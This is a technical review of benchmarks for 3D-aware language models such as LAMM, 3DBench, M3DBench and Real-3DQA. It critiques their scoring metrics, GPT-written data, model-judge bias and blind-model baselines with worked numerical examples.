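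A looser measure would have helped to separate roughly correct object positions from completely wrong ones. Yin and colleagues proposed one, called binary locating, which gives the model credit if its predicted position falls inside the object's true box. On image tasks, LAMM scored 31.2% and LLaVA 14.7%. They also had a GPT model grade answers to image tasks on criteria including accuracy, relevance and fluency, and LLaVA scored slightly higher, with 50.2 to LAMM's 48.4. They didn't report either measure for 3D tasks, so neither helps to explain the 3D results.

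### What 3DBench changed

*3DBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, attempts to fill these gaps for point clouds. It keeps detection, grounding and question answering and adds seven tasks: naming single objects, counting objects, finding the rooms of a house, describing the input, judging the relative positions of objects, explaining how objects are related, and planning a route.

They took their scenes from ProcTHOR, a program that generates random furnished houses, instead of from scans. They produced more than 230,000 question-answer pairs from 30,000 indoor scenes and about 34,000 point clouds of single objects in 93 categories. The training portion alone is about 22 times the size of LAMM's 3D training set. The simulator already has the position of every object, so no one has to annotate the bounding boxes by hand. New houses also reduce the risk that a model has seen the test rooms in training,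 which is a problem with public collections such as ScanNet. But simulated objects are cleaner than scanned ones, and Dai and colleagues had already found that training on computer-made objects transfers poorly to real scans.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced IoU, which gave very low scores, with two more lenient measures. Under "in box", a prediction counts as correct if its centre lies inside the true box. Under "around box", its centre must be within one metre of the true centre. These measures can detect roughly correct locations that IoU would miss, but both ignore the predicted size. "Around box" is very lenient for small objects. If four cups stand within a metre of one another, a model could point to any of them and pass. In a room of ScanNet's average size, a circle of one-metre radius covers about 14% of the floor, so even random guesses at the right height would sometimes succeed.

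For routes, they introduced a measure called path loss. The tester takes the longer of the predicted and true paths, finds the distance from each of its points to the nearest point on the other path, and adds these distances up:

path loss = Σ min ‖a − b‖,

where the sum runs over the points a of the longer path and the minimum over the points b of the other. The route succeeds if the total is below a set threshold. Suppose the true path goes through (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), in metres, and the model gives only (0, 0) and (0, 2). The distances are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the loss is 2. The formula ignores the order of the points, however, so a model that gave the whole true path backwards would have a loss of zero, although a robot following it would start at the destination.

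Language models grade the longer answers. Zhang and colleagues give the grader a list of everything in the scene to make it harder for answers to earn credit for invented objects. The table shows the LAMM model's scores on nine kinds of item, before and after they retrained it on their own data.

| Task | How testers score it | Original LAMM | Retrained on 3DBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a scene | model-graded | 75.9 | 71.7 |
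| Answering questions about a scene | model-graded | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| Naming an object | multiple choice | 3.9 | 23 |
| Counting | multiple choice | 16.7 | 40 |
| Relative position | multiple choice | 31 | 25 |
| Detecting objects | location | Failed | 7.8 |
| Grounding | location | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Finding rooms | location | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| Planning a route | path loss | 6.2 | 24.4 |

The original model scored 75.9 for describing scenes in which it couldn't detect the objects. A fluent description of a typical kitchen will mention many things that most kitchens contain, so giving the grader a list of the real objects doesn't fully prevent a model from scoring well by guessing. After retraining, the model detected slightly more, but its descriptions scored lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because their training text came from GPT-3.5, while LAMM's came from GPT-4, which would mean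 the score depends partly on style.

The score of 3.9% for naming objects probably reflects another extraction problem. Random guessing would score 25% with four options, and 4% even with 25 options. A model that scores lower must either often give answers that match no option or strongly favour wrong options. Zhang and colleagues show a case in which a model returned nothing for a classification item. The rise to 23% may therefore reflect practice with the answer format as much as better recognition of shapes.

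Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues' preprint lists 185 test questions on relative position, so the fall from 31% to 25% amounts to about 11 questions, which could easily be due to chance. It lists only 10 items each for describing scenes and answering questions about them. The published version of *3DBench* lists 100 for each of these and 500 for relative position, yet all the before-and-after scores are identical to those in the preprint. Much larger tests would be unlikely to give exactly the same results, so the published scores probably still come from the smaller ones.

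Zhang and colleagues also tested two other 3D language models, PointLLM and Point-LLM, without retraining them. Both did much better than LAMM on single objects, which the researchers attribute to PointLLM's use of colour and Point-LLM's stronger encoder. Both models nearly failed on whole scenes because their training data contained only single objects.

When Zhang and colleagues retrained LAMM on training sets of different sizes, its performance levelled off at around 20,000 examples. They conclude that attaching an encoder to a language model is not enough for 3D tasks. But all the scenes came from one generator and many of the answers came from templates, so performance may have levelled off because later examples added little new information.

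## M3DBench: instructions that mix text with clicks, regions, images and shapes

LAMM's instructions are all in words, which can be a clumsy way to pick out an object. In a room with six wooden chairs, "the wooden chair" could mean any of them. Adding "the second one from the window" only helps if the room has one window and the chairs stand in a row. Someone in the room would probably point to the chair instead.

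Li and colleagues built M3DBench, a training set and benchmark, in 2023, partly so that users of 3D language models could give instructions by pointing as well as with text. They also thought that earlier training sets, including those for LAMM and 3D-LLM, covered too few tasks for a general assistant, and that LAMM-Bench relied on older tests not designed for free-form answers. A revised version of their paper, with more checks on the data and new results, appeared at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024.

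Similar objects are still a problem for systems that rely on words. *MMCoT³* (2026) describes a model that uses parts of the point cloud while it reasons, and argues that such a model needs a special mechanism for when several objects could fit the question.

### Pointing inside a sentence

A mixed instruction is an ordered sequence I = (x₁, x₂, …, x_M), where each element is either a piece of text or a visual prompt. Li and colleagues use four kinds of visual prompt:

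- A click is the x, y and z coordinates of a point inside an object or on its surface.
- A region is a box with a centre and a size. The team rescales the object's true box by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so the region fits the object only roughly, as a hand-drawn box would.
- An image shows an object. It can come from photographs of the same room, a public photo collection or an image generator.
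- A 3D shape is a point cloud of a single object, from a scan or from the ShapeNet library.

Suppose a user clicks on one of the six chairs and draws a box round a table. The instruction could then have five elements, with all the numbers in metres:

"Is the chair at" + click (1.2, 0.4, 0.5) + "closer to the window or to" + region (centre 2.6, 0.9, 0.4; size 1.4, 0.8, 0.8) + "?"

The model turns each element into tokens separately. For a click, it multiplies the three coordinates by a learned matrix to produce a token like those for words. It encodes a region the same way, using six numbers and another matrix, and it encodes images with CLIP. The team reduces each 3D shape to 1,024 points and rescales it to fit a sphere of radius one. This discards the shape's real size, so a doll's chair and a dining chair could look the same.

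The four kinds of prompt test different abilities. A click gives only a position, so it tests spatial reference, because the model has to connect that position with whatever the point cloud has there. An image of a wooden chair shows what sort of object the user means, but not which of six identical chairs. An image can also give away the answer. In one example the user asks "Does the … have any rungs?", with a picture of a stool filling the gap. If the picture shows the rungs, the model can answer without using the point cloud.

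### Ten tasks

M3DBench covers ten tasks. The last column of the table shows how Li and colleagues scored each one in the 2023 version.

| Task | Example or description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | List every object with its category and box | No result |
| Grounding | Find the trash can to the right of the kitchen counter | Boxes with IoU above 0.25 |
| Object description | Describe the toolbox near a clicked point | Text overlap |
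| Questions about the room | How many chairs are there? | Text overlap |
| Situated questions | Standing at the door and facing the shelf, is the window visible? | Text overlap |
| Comparing regions | Is the trash can or the TV closer to the double doors? | Text overlap |
| Scene description | Describe the whole room in detail | GPT-4 |
| Dialogue | Discuss the room over several turns | GPT-4 |
| Planning | Where should I go for fresh air? | Text overlap |
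| Navigation | Turn spoken-style directions into a path of 3D points | No result |

The dataset has about 327,000 instruction-response pairs, and more than 138,000 of the instructions contain visual prompts. The evaluation set has only about 1,500 pairs. An equal split across the ten tasks would give each about 150, so differences of a few points between models could easily be due to chance.

The list is much broader than LAMM's three 3D tasks. But the two tasks without results, detection and navigation, are among the most useful for a robot. Detection would show whether the model can identify what is in the room, and navigation is the only task whose response is a path a robot could follow.

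### How GPT models wrote the data

Li and colleagues used GPT models because expert annotators need a lot of time to write detailed instructions and responses by hand. The 2024 version describes three stages.

In the first stage, M3DBench generated the pairs from existing datasets, including ScanNet, ScanRefer and Nr3D. For detection, it filled templates with the annotated boxes. For tasks such as dialogue and question answering, it prompted a GPT model with the objects' attributes, human-written descriptions and a few examples to write new pairs.

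The second stage was quality control. A keyword filter removed responses with phrases such as "based on the given description", which reveal that the writer was working from text. To catch invented objects, the team had a GPT model answer the instructions again, given the scene information. Human volunteers compared the new responses with the original ones, and the team rewrote those that conflicted, sometimes more than once.

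The team added visual prompts last. During the first stage, they had kept an ID number for each object in an instruction, so they could later replace that number with a click, region, image or shape without further annotation.

The second stage can catch random mistakes, but it is less likely to catch mistakes that the GPT model makes consistently, because the volunteers compared two responses that the same kind of model had written from similar information. For example, both responses could contain the same wrong guess about which way an armchair faces.

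In their 2023 prompts, Li and colleagues told the GPT model that it was "seeing an object in a 3D scene" and should write as if it could see the surroundings, but gave it only sentences and a list of boxes. One of their sample scene descriptions, of an office, says that certain desks "should be selected" and mentions "the largest highlighted box that is not against a wall". These phrases probably come from Nr3D, whose annotators played a game with coloured boxes on a screen. Nobody standing in the office would see a highlighted box, so a model that described the office accurately would match this text badly.

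*SPARTUN3D* (2024) reports human checks of a similar machine-written dataset of situated questions. Spatial errors occurred mainly in the planning items, which require two steps of spatial reasoning. The checks also found odd ideas about what objects are for. For example, the trash bin was the reference answer to a question about the most accessible object for storing things.

### The baseline models and their results

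No existing model could take mixed instructions, so Li and colleagues built six by combining two 3D encoders (PointNet++, which LAMM also uses, and a Transformer) with three language models (OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna-7B). They reduced each room to 40,000 points. They kept the encoders and language models fixed and trained only the projection layers, which have about 52 million parameters, less than 1% as many as LLaMA-2-7B.

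For each task with a text-overlap score, the table shows the best of the six models. BLEU-4 is out of 100 here. CIDEr can go far above 100 because it runs from 0 to 10 and researchers usually multiply it by 100, making the maximum 1,000 (*ExCap3D*, 2025).

| Task | Best on BLEU-4 | Best on CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Object description | PointNet++ with LLaMA-2, 0.73 | Transformer with OPT, 23.8 |
| Questions about the room | PointNet++ with LLaMA-2, 43.0 | PointNet++ with LLaMA-2, 379.1 |
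| Situated questions | Transformer with OPT, 24.8 | Transformer with OPT, 218.0 |
| Comparing regions | PointNet++ with LLaMA-2, 38.5 | PointNet++ with LLaMA-2, 378.2 |
| Planning | Transformer with OPT, 43.5 | PointNet++ with LLaMA-2, 253.1 |

The very low scores for object description may not mean that the models describe objects badly. The task mixes detailed descriptions of over 100 words with brief ones of fewer than five. One brief reference is "A white door", which has no four-word sequence for BLEU-4 to match.

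PointNet++ does surprisingly well in this table. The PointNet++ models compute features for many points, then keep only the highest value of each feature across the room. The resulting 256 numbers for the whole scene are unlikely to record where dozens of objects are. The Transformer keeps separate tokens for many parts of the room. If the tasks required detailed geometry, it should have been clearly better at comparing regions, but it scored 352 on CIDEr while the best PointNet++ model scored 378.

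In the 2024 version, Li and colleagues dropped Vicuna, leaving four models, and Transformer with OPT now led on every task. PointNet++ with LLaMA-2, which had come first in 2023 on questions about the room, fell from 379 to 183 on CIDEr. Both versions use the same names for the encoders and language models, so the ranking must depend heavily on details of the data or the training. In the new table, all seven planning scores for PointNet++ with LLaMA-2 are identical to its scores for questions about the room, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The project page has a smaller mistake, where Li and colleagues give Transformer with LLaMA-2 the planning score that belongs to Vicuna in the paper.

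The models were much worse at locating objects. In the appendix to the 2023 version, Li and colleagues tested four of them on finding the object an instruction describes. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 3.6% of the predicted boxes had an IoU of at least 0.25 with the true box. The first specialist model for ScanRefer scored 41.2% at the same threshold, although on different test items. LAMM had the same weakness, so it is probably not specific to one model.

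Rounding explains a little of this. The models write each number to one decimal place, so an error of up to 5 cm in each coordinate is unavoidable, and a picture frame less than 5 cm thick gets a box with no depth. But rounding can't be the main reason for the errors on furniture, because a one-metre table that is off by 5 cm along every axis still has an IoU of 0.75.

### Whether pointing helped

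Li and colleagues also compared mixed instructions with text-only ones, using the Transformer with OPT. They scored the answers with ROUGE, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come between them.

| Task | Text only | Mixed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object description | 22.38 | 24.01 | 1.63 |
| Questions about the room | 59.72 | 61.47 | 1.75 |
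| Situated questions | 47.95 | 52.95 | 5.00 |
| Comparing regions | 45.99 | 53.93 | 7.94 |
| Planning | 50.77 | 60.93 | 10.16 |

The gains come from subtracting the scores in their table. Their text gives 9.64 for comparing regions and 9.53 for planning, which don't match.

Mixed instructions helped on all five tasks. The large gain for comparing regions makes sense because those questions mention at least two objects, each of which could be ambiguous. It is harder to say why planning gained the most, since the right plan may not depend on where the person is. For example, someone who wants fresh air should go to the door wherever they start from.

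The comparison combines all four kinds of visual prompt. The prompts may have helped because the model found the clicked object in the point cloud, which would be good evidence of spatial reference, or because it recognised the object in an image, which would be little evidence of 3D understanding. Separate scores for clicks and images would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

To test whether training on some tasks prepares a model for others, Li and colleagues left situated questions and planning out of the training data and tested the models on both. In the 2023 version, Transformer with LLaMA-2 scored 164 on CIDEr for situated questions, compared with 179 after full training, and 58 for planning, compared with 172. Li and colleagues take similar results in the 2024 version as evidence that the models can reason about new tasks, but the scores were only 65 for situated questions,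 compared with 154 after full training, and 29 for planning, compared with 86.

A low score on a new task is also ambiguous, because it could come from unfamiliar phrasing as much as from poor planning. The reference answers for planning have a typical style, such as "You should move to the door to get some fresh air." A model that had never seen this style might answer "The door", which is correct but shares little text with the reference.

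### When the scores disagree

In the 2023 planning results, the best model depends on the metric. Transformer with OPT leads on BLEU-4 (43.46 to 40.76 for PointNet++ with LLaMA-2), ROUGE, and METEOR, which accepts synonyms as matches. PointNet++ with LLaMA-2 leads on CIDEr, 253 to 213.

One likely reason is that CIDEr gives little weight to common phrases. "You should move to the" gets full credit under BLEU but little under CIDEr, so a model that has learned the usual phrasing but often names the wrong object would do better on BLEU. Answer length may also matter. BLEU usually pools the word sequences of all the answers before computing the score, so long answers count for more, while CIDEr averages the scores of individual answers. We can't tell from these scores which model would give a robot better plans.

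A more basic problem is the one that Liu and colleagues point out with BLEU, which can reward a wrong answer and penalise a correct one. For M3DBench's question about what is to the left of someone by the armchair, the reference answer is "The door is on your left." Suppose a model answers "The door is on your right." BLEU-4 is

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. The wrong answer matches 5 of 6 single words, 4 of 5 pairs, 3 of 4 triples and 2 of 3 four-word sequences. Both sentences have six words, so there is no penalty, and the score is

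(5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3)^(1/4) = (1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.76.

Suppose the model instead answers "It is on your left", which is correct. It matches 4 of 5 words, 3 of 4 pairs, 2 of 3 triples and 1 of 2 four-word sequences, which gives 0.67. It is also one word short, so the penalty is e^(1 − 6/5), or about 0.82. The final score is 0.55, well below that of the answer that sends the user to the wrong side of the room.

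ROUGE doesn't fix this, since the wrong answer has five of the six words in the right order and scores 0.83. CIDEr may not help much either, because "left" and "right" probably occur in many of the reference answers and would get relatively little weight, even though the question is about direction. *3DGraphLLM* (2024) also reports the opposite error, where CIDEr gives zero to some correct answers and descriptions of scanned rooms.

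A caption can also score well when it describes the surroundings correctly but names the wrong object. *GaussianVLM* (2025) drops BLEU-4 and CIDEr for object descriptions for this reason. *P³-VLM* (2026) measured how often captions of Nr3D objects named the right category. Several models with competitive text-overlap scores did so less often than a language model that received no visual input.

If a model replaces "door" with "sofa" in the fresh-air answer, the plan leads to the wrong destination but still gets a BLEU-4 score of about 0.70. The best baseline's overall planning score was 0.43 on the same scale. "Go to the door" would be a good plan, but it scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

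The planning task is also narrower than its name suggests. Li and colleagues asked the GPT model for questions about where to go next or how to get from one object to another, with answers of under 50 words. Unlike tests in simulated worlds, M3DBench doesn't carry out the plans, so a model can get full marks for sending a robot to a door even if a table blocks the way. High planning scores are therefore evidence that a model can produce the expected sentence, and perhaps that it can connect objects with their uses, but not that its plans would work.

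### GPT-4 as writer and judge

Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade scene descriptions and dialogue. They chose 39 scenes at random and had GPT-4 write a detailed reference description of each. They then gave GPT-4 the question, the reference and the responses of all six models, and it rated each response from 0 to 100 on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and level of detail. PointNet++ with Vicuna scored highest on both tasks, with 32.37 for description and 46.06 for dialogue. The lowest description score was 9.87.

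A judge that reads whole sentences would probably notice the difference between "left" and "right", but M3DBench uses GPT-4 only for these two tasks, not for the situated questions or plans where direction matters most. GPT-4 also can't see the room, so if a model correctly mentions a lamp that is missing from the reference, GPT-4 can't check whether the lamp exists.

The judge can also be generous. In a sample from the 2024 version, a model describes a cabinet in a kitchen, near the sink. According to the reference, the cabinet is to the left of an office chair, probably in a study. GPT-4 noted the mistake but still gave 40 out of 100, partly because the response painted "a clear and detailed image of a kitchen setting". Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its scores so that they could check them. They also ran the grading three times and averaged the results, which reduces random variation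 but doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

The ranking of the language models also changed with the kind of score. Of the three language models, Vicuna got the highest scores from GPT-4 with each encoder, for both descriptions and dialogue. On the tasks with text-overlap scores, it had the lowest CIDEr in nine of ten comparisons. The tasks are different, and Vicuna may be better at long answers. But its developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so GPT-4 may also have given higher scores to a style close to its own.

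Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage*. They trained copies of one small model on answers written by either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, and had GPT-4o and Gemini judge the results. Each judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers, giving it a win rate that was on average 23.6% higher than the mean of the two judges' win rates. The figure was 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the writers. The effect was close to zero when they paired GPT-4o with LLaMA 3.3. They also found that a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 placed three Vicuna models 1.33 places higher on average than a leaderboard based on human votes.

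Other experiments also point to this kind of bias, but their estimates of its size differ. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. On average, judges gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found that all 12 multimodal models they tested favoured their own image captions.

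Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, are more sceptical. They repeated four earlier studies and compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference came from the judge's uncertainty about hard questions, not from who wrote the answer.

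Even a small bias could matter for M3DBench, because Vicuna led the next language model by 1.3 to 6.7 points. The bias matters less for comparing OPT with LLaMA-2, since both were trained on the same GPT-written data and should get a similar advantage, if any. A future model trained on human descriptions could be at a disadvantage against all three models.

The order of the responses could also bias the judgment. Li and colleagues put all six into one prompt and instructed GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgment. In experiments by Awuni and colleagues, open models judged only two answers at a time, and 55.4% of their verdicts changed when the order was reversed. GPT-4 may be less sensitive to order than those models, but the instruction alone is weak protection against this bias.

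*CapProbe* (2026) calls it circular to score descriptions against references written by GPT-style models. It is better to have the language model answer factual multiple-choice questions using only the description, then check its answers against a key. Scores would still depend on how well that model reads, but a fluent but inaccurate description would no longer get credit for its style. For scanned rooms, testers could write many of the questions from the object labels that ScanNet's annotators have already made.

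## Taking the 3D input away to see whether the questions need it

After training on multiple-choice questions about scanned rooms, the LAMM model gave the reference answer 99.89% of the time, which suggests that it didn't need the 3D scans. Researchers can test for this by removing the 3D input. Two common methods are to train a blind model on the questions and answers alone, and to give an ordinary image model the questions with pictures rendered from the point cloud instead of the point cloud.

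If a blind model does as well on a test as a 3D language model, the test doesn't require the scene in any form, and a high score on it is no evidence of 3D understanding. If an image model does as well, the test may still require visual information about the room, but it doesn't require a point cloud.

### Rendered pictures in place of point clouds

In *Revisiting 3D LLM Benchmarks*, Jin, He and Yang (2025) gave two general image models, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B, rendered pictures in place of the 3D input, along with the question and a few sample questions and answers.

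For single objects, one picture was enough for GPT-4o to outscore the 3D language models. On 3D MM-Vet, a set of model-graded questions about objects, GPT-4o scored 58.1 and the best 3D language model, ShapeLLM-13B, scored 43.2. GPT-4o also led on a captioning test, by 1.3 to 4 points depending on the measure. The questions in 3D MM-Vet help explain this. The five sample questions about a board of sushi include what it is, how many pieces there will be if someone adds two, and what the cuisine's culture is like. Only one is mainly about position (which piece is closer to the chopsticks), and a photograph would answer it.

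The size of GPT-4o's lead is less certain. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is from the same series and might favour GPT-4o's style, though Jin and colleagues describe one case where it favoured ShapeLLM. Both models correctly said that a rusty barrel was not perfectly round, but the judge gave ShapeLLM 100 for a short answer and GPT-4o 36 for a longer one.

The image models did worse than the 3D models on whole rooms. The single view in the table is from above, and the four views are from the four sides of the room.

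| Model and input | ScanQA (CIDEr) | SQA3D (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one view | 47.2 | 44.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, one view | 51.2 | 42.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, four views | 54.0 | 43.2% |
| First 3D model for the dataset | 64.9 | 47.2% |
| Best 3D model in the comparison | 101.4 | 52.6% |

Four views together helped very little, although they show much more of the room than one view does. Jin and colleagues conclude that image models have trouble combining several views into one understanding of a scene.

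To find the best single view for each ScanQA question, they then had Qwen2-VL answer 20 times from each of five viewpoints, averaged the scores for each viewpoint, and kept the highest average. CIDEr rose to 71.2, above the first 3D model's score but still well below the best one's.

The method selects views by comparing the model's answers with the reference, and the selected view doesn't always show the answer, so the results don't establish that image models mainly lack the right view. One question asks what is under the long kitchen counter, and the reference is "brown kitchen cabinets". The selected view showed neither the counter nor the cabinets, and the model presumably guessed "kitchen cabinet" from general knowledge. Another view showed the counter clearly, but the model answered "black dishwasher", which scored lower.

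Jin and colleagues also tried choosing the view from the positions of the objects in the question, without comparing any answers. CIDEr was then only 53.9, about the same as with four views. Something blocked the object in some of the chosen views, so the comparison isn't perfect, but much of the gain from the "best" view probably came from selecting answers that happened to match the reference, which a robot couldn't do.

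From these results they draw several principles for test builders:

- Use complex scenes or objects with an intricate structure.
- Ask about details that no single picture shows.
- Ask what is peculiar to this scene, including things that violate common sense.
- Accept several correct answers, and use a language model as the judge instead of text-overlap scores.

They also want testers to report 3D abilities separately from those that text or pictures could provide. The third principle seems especially useful, because a cup in the sink is a much better test than a cup on the table. The last one solves the wording problem but introduces the biases of model judges.

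Jin and colleagues note that they tested only two image models on a few benchmarks, and that rendered point clouds lose detail that photographs would keep. The most important limitation they list is that the 3D models had been trained on the benchmarks' training data or on similar tasks, while the image models were given only a few examples.

This last limit weakens one of their main arguments, that the tasks where image models do worse are the ones that really require 3D abilities. ScanQA and SQA3D would be good tests by that standard, but the 3D models may be ahead on them because they have learned how the annotators write. For example, an image model that answered "rectangle" got zero on all four text-overlap scores because the reference was "rectangular". When Zhang and colleagues compared text, images and point clouds, image models with comparable training did best. *ViewMind3D* (2026)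 has GPT-4.1 answer ScanQA questions without training on the task, and its results are comparable to 3D-LLM's on several measures.

### Training the same model without the scene

A blind model avoids this problem because it can be trained the same way as the model with the scene. *SQA3D* (2022), which introduced the dataset, already reported a blind model with 43.7% exact match, compared with 47.2% for the best model with the 3D scan and 90.1% for people. On questions that begin with "Can", the blind model and the best 3D model both scored 69.5%. The scan helped more on "What" questions, where the blind model scored 26.8% and the best 3D model scored 33.5%. The team had removed questions to make the answers more evenly distributed, which should have made guessing common answers less effective.

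The gap is still only a few points for newer models built on language models. For *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?* (ICLR 2026), Ma, Sun and colleagues trained a blind copy of the 3D language model LEO. On SQA3D, LEO scored 52.2% and the blind copy 50.6%, using a refined exact match that accepts some differences in wording. Another model, Chat-Scene, scored 57.2% with the scene and 51.4% without it. On ScanQA, the blind LEO scored slightly higher than the original, 33.0% to 32.3%. A 3D model's lead over GPT-4o on ScanQA is therefore not good evidence that the model understands the rooms.

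Some questions can practically be answered from their wording alone. One asks what instrument in front of you is "ebony and ivory", and another asks what on your left gives you natural light.

Multiple choice makes the problem worse. In *Does Your 3D Encoder Really Work?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turned ScanQA into a four-option test, taking the wrong options from answers to similar questions. Their model scored 89.8% with the 3D scene and 89.6% without it. This is close to the check needed to explain LAMM's result, although the model and the options are different. The similar scores make it much more plausible that LAMM learned to answer from the text.

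The options themselves seem to reveal the answer. When Li, Zhou and colleagues removed two of the three wrong options, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 75.7%, although guessing between two options should be easier than guessing among four. The model had presumably learned which option in a typical set tends to be correct.

### Removing the scene after training

LEO and its blind copy could be right about different questions, so similar scores don't prove that LEO ignores the scene. Ma and colleagues found that the blind copy also correctly answered roughly two-thirds of the questions LEO got right. LEO's other correct answers might depend on the scene, but two blind copies trained separately would also disagree on some questions.

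Another approach is to train the model normally and remove parts of the input only when testing it. Ma and colleagues did this with LEO on SQA3D.

| Input at test time | Refined exact match |
|---|---|
| Everything | 52.2% |
| Shuffled 3D input | 46.7% |
| No 3D input | 43.3% |
| No description of where the asker is | 51.7% |
| No 3D input and no such description | 30.1% |

LEO does use its 3D input, since its score falls by about nine points without it. But the score falls by only half a point without the description of where the asker stands and which way they face, even though every SQA3D question is supposed to depend on that description. LEO probably gets something closer to a list of the objects in the room than information about what is on the asker's left.

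Removing the scene from a trained model can also exaggerate how much the questions need it. Zhang and colleagues masked all the scene input of five 3D language models. On ScanQA, 3D-LLM fell only from 34.5% to 30.5%, but LL3DA fell from 34.4% to 1.2%. Yet when Li, Zhou and colleagues built a model on LL3DA's design, its CIDEr score stayed between 76.6 and 77.4 whether they used the trained encoder, an untrained one or zeros in place of the encoder's output. They appear to have retrained the model each time, so it could adapt. LL3DA probably failed the masking test because the masked input was unlike its training data, so its drop is not good evidence that the questions need the scene.

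A more selective test hides only the objects each question is about. Zhang and colleagues could do this with LEO because it has one token per object. A model that uses the scene to answer a question about the cabinet by the sink should do much worse when the cabinet and the sink are masked, but LEO's ScanQA score fell only from 29.5% to 26.5%. Other tokens may have carried some information about the masked objects.

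### How much of the drop comes from the filter

Ma and colleagues used blind models to build a harder version of SQA3D, called Real-3DQA. They took three 3D language models (LEO, Chat-Scene and 3D-LLM) and trained a blind copy of each. They removed any question that a model and its blind copy both answered correctly, as well as questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text. This left 1,485 of the 3,519 test questions. The scores below are plain exact match.

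| Model | Used in the filter | SQA3D | Real-3DQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | Yes | 47.8% | 7.5% |
| LEO | Yes | 49.4% | 14.3% |
| Chat-Scene | Yes | 54.4% | 17.0% |
| Chat-3D v2 | No | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT4Scene | No | 60.6% | 33.1% |

On their project page, Ma and colleagues say the drops, of up to 92%, show that the earlier scores came largely from language shortcuts. But part of the drop follows from how the filter works. Suppose a 3D model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, its blind copy answers 48, and both are right on 40. The filter removes those 40, leaving the 3D model with 10 correct answers out of 60. The same model's score falls from 50% to 17% because the filter removed only questions it got right.

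This would happen even if the models guessed at random. On 100 yes-or-no questions, two such models would each get about 50 right, and both would be right on about 25 of the same questions. Filtering out those 25 leaves each model with about 25 correct out of 75, or 33%, although random guessing on yes-or-no questions normally scores 50%. A low score on Real-3DQA therefore can't be compared with the usual chance rate.

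A filter based on one model and its blind copy also doesn't change the 3D model's lead in correct answers, because it removes the same questions from both. In the first example, the 3D model leads by two questions before and after filtering. The full filter does change the lead, because it also removes questions based on the other models. Under refined exact match, LEO's lead over its blind copy grew from about 56 questions to about 82, while Chat-Scene's shrank from about 204 to about 114. Even on the filtered questions, LEO scored only 5.5 points higher than its blind copy, and Chat-Scene only 7.7 points higher than its own.

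The two models that were not used in the filter provide better evidence. Chat-3D v2's score fell even further than LEO's, but Chat-3D v2 is an earlier model from much the same team as Chat-Scene, so it may get the same questions right. GPT4Scene works from images and is less closely related to the filter models. Its score fell by less than half, and the filter could not have targeted questions that GPT4Scene had guessed correctly. Some of the drop is probably still due to selection, since questions that are easy for other models tend to be easy for many reasons.

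A human score on the remaining questions would help show how hard they are. We can estimate a lower limit from the original dataset. If people get 90.1% of all 3,519 questions right, they miss about 350. Even if all of those were among the 1,485 remaining questions, people would still get about 76% of the remaining questions right. GPT4Scene's 33.1% is far below that, so faulty questions and strict scoring can't explain most of its errors. The low scores show a real weakness, although the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a model relied on shortcuts.

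### Turning the observer around

Ma and colleagues also tested whether models give correct answers when the observer turns. In their example, someone in a room faces a trash can and asks, "What is on my right?", and the answer is the whiteboard. If the person turns 90, 180 or 270 degrees in place, the answer changes. A GPT model wrote the new versions from a list of the objects and their relations, and people and several image models checked them. About 5% of its outputs were wrong, and the reviewers corrected or discarded them. The final test has 750 questions, each in four versions.

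Let P₁ be the percentage of questions for which a model answers at least one version correctly, P₂ the percentage for at least two, and so on. The overall measure is the Viewpoint Rotation Score:

VRS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄) / 4.

The average of P₁ to P₄ is the same as the average accuracy over all the versions, although Ma and colleagues describe it as stricter than the usual scores. If a model answers three of a question's four versions correctly, the question counts towards P₁, P₂ and P₃ but not P₄, so it contributes 3/4, the share of versions the model got right. The same is true for any other number. For LEO, the score is (46.9 + 8.1 + 1.6 + 0.4) / 4, or about 14.3%, the same figure a tester would get by marking all 3,000 answers separately.

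The strict measure, P₄, is the percentage of questions for which a model answered all four versions correctly. It was 0.5% for GPT4Scene (about four questions out of 750), 0.4% for LEO and 0.1% or less for the other three models.

Such low figures are hard to interpret alone, because a model that is right 14% of the time would rarely get all four versions right even if it used some information about the room. The table compares LEO with two hypothetical models that have the same average accuracy. The first answers each version independently, so its chance of getting all four right is 0.1425⁴. The second gets every version right for about one room in seven and every version wrong for the rest.

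| Versions correct | LEO | Independent answers | Perfect in one room of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 46.9% | 45.9% | 14.3% |
| At least two | 8.1% | 10.0% | 14.3% |
| At least three | 1.6% | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| All four | 0.4% | 0.04% | 14.3% |

LEO's results are very close to the independent model's. When it correctly answers what is on someone's right, it is hardly more likely to answer correctly after they turn round. It gets two or more versions right slightly less often than it would if its answers were independent, which would make sense if it often repeats the same answer when the person turns. The GPT model was instructed to produce versions with different answers, so a model that always repeated itself would usually be right at most once. LEO's insensitivity to the description of where the asker stands is also consistent with such repetition.

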